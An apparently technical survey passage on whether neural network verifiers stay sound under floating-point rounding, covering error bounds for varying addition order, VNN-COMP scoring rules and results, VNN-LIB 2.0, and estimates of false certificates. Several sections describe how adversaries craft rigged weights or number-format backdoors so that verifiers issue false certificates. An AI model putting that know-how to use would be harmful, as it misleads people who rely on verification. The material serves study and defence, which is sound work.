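Szász and colleagues say they know of no method that is sound when the order of addition can vary, despite claims to the contrary. This is fair for the tools they tested, and the earlier counterexample to GPUPoly's claim of soundness in any order supports it. Their statement does not apply to the standard error bound, which is the same for every order.

For 1 + 1 + 2^24, each term passes through at most two additions, and the bound is just over 2. Every order must therefore give a result within about 2 of 16,777,218. The program that returns 16,777,216 is off by 2, which is almost the full bound. For nine ones and 2^24, the bound is just over 9 and the worst order is off by exactly 9. For the float32 version of Order3, the bound is about 1,026, so the verifier must allow for any value from −514 to 1,538. That range includes 0, which triggers the backdoor,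 so the verifier could not certify the network.

A verifier that starts from its own rounded sum has to count the rounding allowance twice, once for its own error and once for the deployed program's, because the two errors may be in opposite directions.

Murray's certifier uses this bound, so it covers any order of addition. Bound propagation could do the same. If DeepPoly or DeepZ widened every weight into an interval by a relative amount of γₙ (or γₙ₊₁, if the bias counts as another term) and added a small term for underflow, its proof would cover every order in every layer. In float64, with 512 neurons per layer, the relative width would be about 2^-44. This is a million times smaller than the 2^-24 per product in Murray's generous float32 version of GPUPoly, so the verifier would probably lose few certificates. In float32 the allowance would be hundreds of times larger than in that version,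 which already lost many certificates.

The bound, like Miné's error terms, must be computed for the deployed format or a coarser one. A bound computed for float32 also covers a float64 run of the same weights, because float64 rounding errors are smaller. If the format can vary, the verifier should therefore use the coarsest one. In bfloat16, however, n·u is already 3.1 at 784 inputs, which makes the bound useless.

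Graphics cards often greatly reduce this problem by multiplying float16 numbers and adding the products in float32. A product of two float16 numbers fits exactly into float32, so for 3,072 terms the factor in the bound drops from 3.5 to about 0.0007. Most of what remains comes from rounding the final sum back to float16. A certificate that uses the smaller factor would hold only for hardware that adds this way. Murray leaves this case to future work, along with fused operators and hardware-specific routines.

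The table shows which changes each method covers, assuming the method is sound for the program it was designed for. A bit-by-bit model of a single program covers none of them.

| Change in the deployed program | Outward-rounded intervals along one order | Standard error bound γₙ for the deployed format |
|---|---|---|
| Different order of addition | Not covered | Covered |
| Fused multiply-add | Covered, if the order stays the same | Covered |
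| Flushing subnormals to zero | Not covered | Covered with Murray's larger constants |
| Higher precision | Covered, if the order stays the same | Covered |
| Lower precision | Not covered | Not covered |
| Merged layers | Not covered | Not covered, unless the verifier analyses the merged weights |
| Winograd convolution | Not covered | Not covered |

Murray's constants for flushing cover the network that multiplies a subnormal difference by 2^127. They allow an error of 2^-126 in the subtraction, which the next layer scales up to 2, more than the gap between the two possible results. The constants are valid only if no weight or bias is subnormal, so the certifier must check this too. Winograd convolution needs its own error bound, which must account for the large intermediate terms that the direct method never forms.

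### The options for a user

The most precise option is to fix the deployment environment and verify the exact program that runs in it. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. A library's deterministic mode is not enough, because it makes the program repeat the same order of additions but doesn't give the verifier that order. The user would also have to disable auto-tuning, fix the batch size, and verify again after changing the graphics card or updating the library.

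Alternatively, the deployed program can use a summation algorithm that gives the same result in any order, such as those published by Demmel, Ahrens and Nguyen. One approach splits every term into a multiple of a common unit and a remainder, and adds the two groups separately. The unit depends only on the largest term and the number of terms. For 1, 1 and 2^24 with a unit of 2, the multiples are 0, 0 and 2^24 and the remainders are 1, 1 and 0. Both sums are exact in every order, so the program always returns 2^24 + 2. The approach takes several operations per term instead of one, and the verifier still has to model the rounding in the algorithm's last step. Fixed-point networks also give the same result in any order, and Szász and colleagues mention them as a promising route.

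The remaining option is to leave the program unchanged and widen the bounds until they cover every order of addition. This suits a user who can't control the hardware but knows the number format and that the program computes ordinary dot products. In Murray's float32 tests of his certifier, widening the bounds worsened the results substantially only on CIFAR-10.

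## How does the VNN-COMP competition judge counterexamples that depend on rounding?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers check each reported counterexample by running the network in one reference program. A counterexample that depends on rounding may pass this check on one machine and fail it on another, which affected the results in 2025. The organisers changed the rules for 2026, but they still have no comparable check for a false proof.

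### Answers and points

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The network is a file in ONNX, a standard format for trained networks. The property is a file in VNN-LIB, a language that describes a counterexample by the limits on its input and the condition on its output. A tool answers "holds" if it has shown that no counterexample exists and "violated" if it has found one, which it must supply.

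A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving a property or correctly showing that it is violated, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores 0 for a time-out or "unknown". For each set of related problems, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100, then add up each tool's scaled scores.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, give the rule for when tools disagree, which has stayed the same since. A "violated" answer counts as correct only if the tool that gave it supplies a valid counterexample. If no tool does, "holds" is accepted and earns 10 points.

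The organisers test a counterexample by running the network on it in ONNX Runtime, a common program for executing ONNX files. Tools were also supposed to list the network's output, but in 2024 some outputs were missing and others differed from ONNX Runtime's. The rules were ambiguous about such cases, so the organisers ignored the listed outputs. Whether a borderline counterexample is accepted therefore depends on ONNX Runtime's rounding.

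### Two sets of results in 2025

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines' rounding errors differed. They had not noticed this in earlier years. They published one set of results that counts a counterexample only if ONNX Runtime's output violates the property exactly, and another that allows a tolerance of 10^-6.

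| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, tolerance 10^-6 | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

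Only the fifth and sixth places swapped, as Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. The official ranking uses no tolerance.

The tolerance changed only the scoring of "holds" answers. Every tool has the same number of correct "violated" answers with and without it. With the tolerance, NNV has 19 fewer correct "holds" answers and 19 more wrong answers, and the two changes are also equal for every other tool. Tools therefore seem to have earned points for finding borderline counterexamples with or without the tolerance, but those counterexamples refuted other tools' "holds" answers only with it.

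In total, the tolerance changed the judgment of 433 "holds" answers from correct to wrong. SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches near the extreme outputs, gave 382 of them. Its developer describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. The other 51 answers came from four verifiers. Those answers are not necessarily false, because their counterexamples may violate the property only when the tolerance is applied.

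### The 2026 rules

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, object to tolerances because they change the problem. If a counterexample is allowed to lie slightly outside the permitted region, one tool can prove the original property while another refutes the relaxed version, and both answers count as correct.

The 2026 VNN-COMP rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and refutes any "holds" answer to the same problem. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10^-4, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample doesn't refute other tools' "holds" answers.

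The two-input classifier shows the effect of each rule. In the box around x = (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.375 − 2^-25, the smallest exact margin is 2x₂ − 0.25 = 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8, at x₂ = 0.125 + 2^-25, so the property holds for the real-arithmetic network. Suppose that the property file counts a tie between the classes as a violation, the reference program runs in float32, and tools submit four counterexamples, all with x₁ = 1.

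| x₂ | Exact margin | Float32 margin | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10^-6 on input and output | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 + 2^-25 | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 0 | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 0.125 (just outside the box) | 0 | 0 | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| 0.125 + 2^-22 | 4.8 × 10^-7 | 4.8 × 10^-7 | Invalid | Valid | Points only |
| 0.125 + 2^-16 | 3.1 × 10^-5 | 3.1 × 10^-5 | Invalid | Invalid | Points only |

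In the first row, the exact sum x₁ + x₂ is 1.125 + 2^-25, which rounds to 1.125. The difference x₁ − x₂ rounds to 0.875, and adding 0.25 gives class B a score that is also 1.125. The scores tie, so the counterexample is valid under all three rules. A verifier that correctly proved the property for the real-arithmetic network would lose 150 points. In float64 the margin is 2^-24, so the same input would be valid only with a tolerance.

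The second row is the case that Ladner and colleagues wanted to exclude. In the last two rows, a tool gets 10 points for a counterexample that is false in both exact arithmetic and float32, because the competition avoids penalising tools whose own arithmetic differs slightly from ONNX Runtime's.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output may differ from the real-arithmetic output that many verifiers assume, and that a counterexample very close to the boundary could still change status. Specifying one reference program makes the outcome reproducible, but a different program could give a different outcome. The processor also varied, because the organisers used the type of machine each team chose. The teams chose two types, and ONNX Runtime may use different routines on them.

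### How the 2026 results came out

The organisers presented the results in Lisbon in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Thirteen tools took part, and these were the top five:

| Tool | Score | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
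| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |

VNN-COMP counts missing or invalid counterexamples as wrong answers, along with refuted "holds" answers, so the number of wrong answers doesn't measure how often rounding led to a false proof. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers, and its developer reports that a late bug in the code that processed its counterexamples made those counterexamples invalid.

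A "correct" score is also weaker evidence for a "holds" answer than for a "violated" answer. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote mostly with an AI coding tool, gave 1,161 correct "violated" answers, each with an input that the organisers could run. Its 1,947 correct "holds" answers were counted as correct because no valid counterexample refuted them.

### Does VNN-LIB 2.0 fix an arithmetic?

A property file could settle some borderline cases in advance by stating which arithmetic it refers to. Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB standard had no way to specify this. Daggitt announced version 2.0 in December 2025 (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains how the new version handles numbers.

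Each input and output now has a declared type, such as float32, and only inputs of the declared type can count as counterexamples. VNN-LIB does not define how the network computes outputs from those inputs, or how to compare and add the numbers. For that it relies on a separate definition of the model format, which in practice means the ONNX version recorded in the network's file. But ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, and Roy and colleagues say it has not announced a release date.

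VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore lets a query declare a number type but does not fully specify the arithmetic. In the small classifier, every sum has two terms, so declaring float32 and assuming the usual rounding is enough to decide that the property fails. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the result also depends on the order of addition, which declaring float32 does not specify.

The alternative is to declare every number as "real". The tool may then treat the network as a function on real numbers, and the query's writer accepts that the answer may be false for the program. Roy and colleagues included this type because many existing verifiers work this way and they did not want the standard to exclude them. Under this type, the property of the small classifier holds, and the first counterexample in the table would not refute the property if the organisers evaluated that counterexample exactly.

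In 2026 every problem set in the main track had a version in the new language. Tools handled most of these versions and used the old ones for the rest. Ladner and colleagues want to move fully to version 2.0 next year. To match a "real" query, the organisers would also have to evaluate counterexamples in exact arithmetic, or at least bound ONNX Runtime's rounding error.

### Why a false proof is harder to catch

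The organisers can check a "violated" answer quickly by running the network on the one input it concerns, which exposes any false counterexample caused by rounding. No number of runs can confirm a "holds" answer, because it covers every input in the region, so the organisers discover a false proof caused by rounding only if another tool submits a valid counterexample.

A false certificate may never be detected, because verifiers can all miss the same error. Eight verifiers missed Szász and colleagues' number-format backdoor. If they had competed against each other, each false certificate would have earned 10 points unless one of the tools had found the backdoor by running the network in the right format.

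A "holds" answer earns 10(1 − p) − 150p points on average, where p is the chance that another tool refutes it. This is positive whenever p is below 1/16, so a tool can gain from a doubtful proof if a counterexample is hard enough to find.

The penalty also seems to have a limit. In 2025, the tolerance caused 382 more of SobolBox's answers to be counted as wrong, for a penalty of 57,300 points before scaling. That is more than twice the 25,750 points that α,β-CROWN earned on the whole main track, yet SobolBox's score fell by only 64. The organisers apparently prevent a tool's score on one set of problems from falling far below zero, so a tool that is unsound on one set loses little more than its points for that set.

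PyRAT, which guarantees outward rounding only on CPUs, ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 but on one with a GPU in 2026. The rules gave the team no points for keeping outward rounding, which could help its score only by preventing an answer that another tool would have refuted.

The choice of problems affects how many false proofs are found. For the CIFAR-100 set, the α,β-CROWN team kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the problems, to help expose unsound tools. For a set of vision transformers (image classifiers built on the same design as language models), the team removed nearly all such images and warns that the set may not reveal soundness errors. In 2024 the team still found a soundness error in Marabou's results on that set. Marabou had passed the problem to Gurobi, which reported that no counterexample existed in cases where the Marabou team expected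 one. Brix and colleagues do not give a cause.

Problems with known answers are a more direct test. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, and in 2025 every property in it was false. SAT ReLU, which encodes 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, is probably more sensitive to rounding. Each input stands for a true or false value, and one output is positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample needs that output to be at most 0, so the valid inputs are isolated points with no margin for error. If rounding raises a verifier's lower bound on that output from 0 to 10^-8, the verifier wrongly rules out a real solution and answers "holds".

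The organisers do not yet use the known answers to decide which tool is right, though Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both list this as an idea to explore. Their longer-term goal is to require every "holds" answer to come with a proof that a separate program could check. Proofs like Marabou's would still not show that the property holds when ONNX Runtime executes the network.

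## How much does floating-point unsoundness matter in practice?

Researchers found all the false certificates described so far in experiments and competitions, not in deployed systems. Opinions differ on how much these errors matter. Some consider false certificates a curiosity because rounding errors are so small compared with the margins of trained networks. Others hold that a proof with a known gap does not count as a proof, especially when someone may exploit the gap. A third view is that verifiers should not have targeted the real-arithmetic network in the first place.

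### Small errors and large margins

Tool developers mostly treat rounding error as negligible without arguing that it is. Kaulen and colleagues published each team's description of its own tool for the 2025 competition. Of the teams behind α,β-CROWN, CORA, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV and PyRAT, only PyRAT's claims floating-point soundness. The α,β-CROWN team mentions floating point only under hardware, where it says the tool runs in 32 or 64 bits.

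The best evidence for this view is that Murray found no false certificates when he searched around the test images of ordinary float32 networks at the usual radii. He accepts that a real-arithmetic certifier is sound in practice for those networks, inputs and radii. But he attributes this to the rounding errors being tiny, which the certifier does not check.

Ordinary programming errors also seem to cause more false proofs than rounding does. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. Any proof of a property that one of these counterexamples violates is false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced up to 10 such proofs, and the 2023 version of Marabou produced 29.

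The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, which both tools use to compute bounds. It treated the stride of every average-pooling layer as equal to the window width, so its bounds were wrong when the two differed. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how their tool works with Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause. Rounding probably doesn't explain most of these errors, because training aimed to give the wrong class a lead of 0.01, which is large compared with float32 errors in networks of this size. However, the benchmark was not designed to expose rounding errors, so it can't show how often they cause a false proof.

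### An estimate for 10,000 certificates

If a complete verifier, which has no slack, issues 10,000 certificates, and the smallest margins in the certified regions are spread evenly between 0 and 2, then each interval of 0.0002 contains one certificate on average. A rounding error of 0.0002 in the margin would therefore put roughly one certificate in doubt. The even spread is an assumption, but only the density near zero affects the result.

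A certificate is in doubt if its smallest margin is less than the floating-point deviation. For float32, the deviation can be taken as 10^-6, because Jia and Rinard's attack always succeeded against margins slightly below that. This estimate can be scaled to other formats by assuming that the deviation is proportional to the unit roundoff.

Murray's counterexamples to ordinary networks support this assumption. Their radii ranged from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 in float32 and from 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 in float16. The float16 radii are about 4,500 to 10,000 times larger, and float16's unit roundoff is 8,192 times larger than float32's.

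| Format | Unit roundoff relative to float32 | Assumed deviation | Certificates in doubt, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.005 |
| float16 | 8,192 | 0.008 | 41 |
| bfloat16 | 65,536 | 0.066 | 328 |
| 8-bit float with 4 significant bits | 1,048,576 | 1.05 | 5,243 |

Rounding puts one certificate in two million in doubt in float32 and one in 244 in float16. A user who certifies 10,000 images in float32 would probably never encounter a false certificate. A certificate in doubt is false only if rounding also pushes the margin the wrong way at the critical input. With a looser certifier, slack in the bounds would keep many of these certificates true despite rounding.

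A user who needs a proof has to allow for the worst-case deviation instead of a typical one. A float32 allowance of 0.005 would put 25 certificates in doubt, the same share that Murray's certifier lost on MNIST (24 of 9,574). In float16 the corresponding allowance would be about 41, far above the largest margin, so every certificate would be in doubt. The share depends heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10, Murray's worst-case allowance removed 2,722 of 4,612 certificates, or 59%, even in float32.

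In the 2025 competition, the organisers allowed a tolerance of 10^-6 and counted 51 of the 6,432 "holds" answers from the six tools other than SobolBox as wrong. That is about 79 in 10,000, compared with 0.005 in 10,000 in the estimate. Several tools may have given the same wrong answer to the same problem, so the 51 answers probably cover fewer than 51 distinct problems.

One possible reason for the difference is that some competition problems are borderline by design, such as the encoded logical formulas whose solutions have no margin. Another is that the tolerance is fixed and may be large relative to the scores of some networks. The estimate is therefore a reasonable guide for image classifiers at ordinary radii, but not for every verification problem.

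### Low-precision deployment

The argument that rounding errors are too small to matter assumes float32, which many deployed networks no longer use. Manino and colleagues note that specialised hardware may favour bfloat16 or the 8-bit floating-point formats that Nvidia, ARM and Intel support. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) describes how engineers verify a network on servers or ordinary computers, then reduce its precision because an embedded device cannot run the original fast enough, after which the guarantee no longer applies.

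The estimate probably overstates the problem for hardware that multiplies in low precision but adds in float32, though such hardware still rounds the stored weights and each layer's results. The estimate for 8-bit floats is especially crude, because an error of about 1 in the scores is too large for a simple proportional rule. A developer would notice if such errors made the network inaccurate, but a network can keep its test accuracy and still lose the property that the verifier proved.

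Low precision also weakens the argument that false certificates involve only unrealistic images. Murray's float32 radii were too small for the certified region to contain a second 8-bit image. The largest float16 radius, 0.009, is big enough to include changes of one brightness level (about 0.004) in a few pixels, but it is still at least 15 times smaller than the usual certified radii. Murray's search at the usual radii used only float32, so it does not show whether ordinary float16 networks have false certificates at those radii.

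The available remedies are also weakest at low precision. Murray's certifier handles small fully connected float32 networks in milliseconds on a laptop, so for these networks *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* is too pessimistic in calling the known remedies far too inefficient for practical use. But in float16, neither his certifier nor GPUPoly certifies anything on any of the networks he tested, so users of such networks can't currently replace a doubtful certificate with a sound one from either tool.

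### A proof with a known gap

People who insist on soundness object to judging certificates by how often they are false, because the advantage of verification over testing is that it covers inputs nobody has tried. If a user trusts a certificate because false ones are rare among test images, the certificate offers little more than a good test result, and an attacker will look for inputs that the test images miss.

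Numerical faults have also caused accidents in software that doesn't use neural networks. Manino and colleagues cite type conversion errors that destroyed a $370 million rocket and contributed to soldiers' deaths through a faulty air-defence missile. These accidents show that numerical details matter in safety-critical systems, but not how often neural network certificates fail.

A false certificate can also invalidate proofs that rely on it. *Vehicle* (2024) describes a tool that connects neural network verifiers to proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs. A proof about a whole system, such as a vehicle and its controller, can then use the network's verified property as a step, which the proof assistant has to accept without checking. If the property holds only for the real-arithmetic network, the conclusion about the system does not follow.

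Every proof about a machine relies on some assumptions. A proof that clearly states that it covers the real-arithmetic network is still valid, but it becomes misleading when someone treats it as a guarantee about the program. Closing the rounding gap alone would not provide that guarantee, because verifiers can have other errors, such as the pooling error in auto_LiRPA.

### Who could exploit the gap

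The evidence mostly suggests that rounding error is negligible for ordinary float32 image classifiers when nobody is trying to exploit it. Murray's search found no false certificates, and randomized smoothing gave nearly the same results when a sound sampler replaced the standard noise. There is less evidence for other tasks. Some competition problems require a controller to satisfy a property in every state within given limits, not just near one input. Enlarging the region can reduce the smallest margin but never increase it, so rounding is more likely to matter there.

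Jia and Rinard's results show that false certificates are practical to find, at least against a complete verifier, when the adversary chooses the input to be certified. If someone else has already chosen and certified the image, the adversary can only search the region around it, which Murray tried without success.

An adversary gains from a false robustness certificate only if someone relies on it for a different, nearby input. A system that certifies every input separately would be harder to fool, because the misclassified input is close to a tie between classes and would usually fail its own check. Accepting only 8-bit images would also block many of these attacks, but Murray points out that this does not help with data such as particle-physics measurements, which are not restricted to a fixed set of levels.

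The danger is much greater when the adversary supplies the weights. Murray's added biases made the deviation about a million times larger without changing the Lipschitz constants. That increase would raise the float32 deviation in the estimate from 10^-6 to 1 and put half of the certificates in doubt. Murray's search refuted up to 7.9% of the certificates for his rigged networks, and it could have missed other false ones. Zombori and colleagues' backdoor made every certificate for the modified classifier false.

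The adversary decides how large the rounding errors will be, so the margins of ordinary networks offer no protection here. A buyer who relies on a certificate for a network from an outside supplier therefore needs a sound verifier. Murray's verifier is sound, although it certifies nothing on the rigged networks.

An adversary who knows the deployment environment can build a network that misbehaves only there, as Szász and colleagues did. Exact arithmetic does not help the verifier, because the network can be harmless when computed exactly. Szász and colleagues say the underlying problem is that results depend on the order of operations, which can vary unpredictably, rather than the size of the rounding errors. The attack normally requires control of the weights and accurate knowledge of the environment. One of the networks Szász and colleagues built did not misbehave in any environment they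 tried.

An adversary who controls only the environment has less power. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations. Without rigged weights, reordering usually changes the scores only slightly, so this attack should work mainly on inputs whose top scores are already nearly tied.

### Verifying the program instead of the formula

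The third view is that rounding is only one of many differences between the network a tool verifies and the program people use. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues make this case in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. The gap between them begins before any rounding, when a developer converts the original network to ONNX for the verifier. This conversion is largely manual and unverified, and ONNX offers no way to translate the result back. A certificate therefore covers the converted network, which may differ from the original.

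The program that runs the network adds other differences besides merged layers and the order of addition. For example, many programs subtract the same number from every score before computing a softmax, to avoid overflow. This leaves the probabilities unchanged in real arithmetic but changes the rounding, and a user can learn about it only from the source code.

Cordeiro and colleagues also cite large differences in accuracy between platforms. One group found a 2.9% difference when repeating the same training run, and another found 6% across an image-recognition system that included the camera. Implementation details therefore matter, but these figures are weak evidence about false certificates, because training differences do not affect a proof about a finished network and camera noise is a change in the input.

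Cordeiro and colleagues would accept either a verifier that checks the actual program or a proof that any guarantee about the converted network also holds for the program. Software verifiers take the first approach, but they still fail on most whole networks. Murray's deviation bound partly achieves the second, since it carries a real-arithmetic proof over to programs that compute ordinary dot products. In the long term, Cordeiro and colleagues propose a single programming language for building networks, stating their properties and describing the floating-point numbers they use. No such language exists yet.

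Standards for safety-critical systems could help by defining what a network file should compute. In 2024 the ONNX documentation described convolution in one sentence with no mathematical definition, and for some other operations it referred readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. A working group is writing a formal definition of part of ONNX with safety-related systems in mind, which may fill some of these gaps.

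Roy and colleagues designed VNN-LIB 2.0 so that a property can refer to several networks at once. Under the old version, users had to merge the network files first, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. The new standard also lets a property refer to hidden layers and declare number types. But a property still describes the mathematical function a network represents, not how a file or program computes it. Roy and colleagues chose this so that users don't have to rewrite a property every time they re-export the network.

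The main difficulty with verifying the program is that, although the proof covers exactly what runs, the user may have to repeat it after every software or hardware update. A proof about the formula remains valid after these updates, but it may not cover the program.
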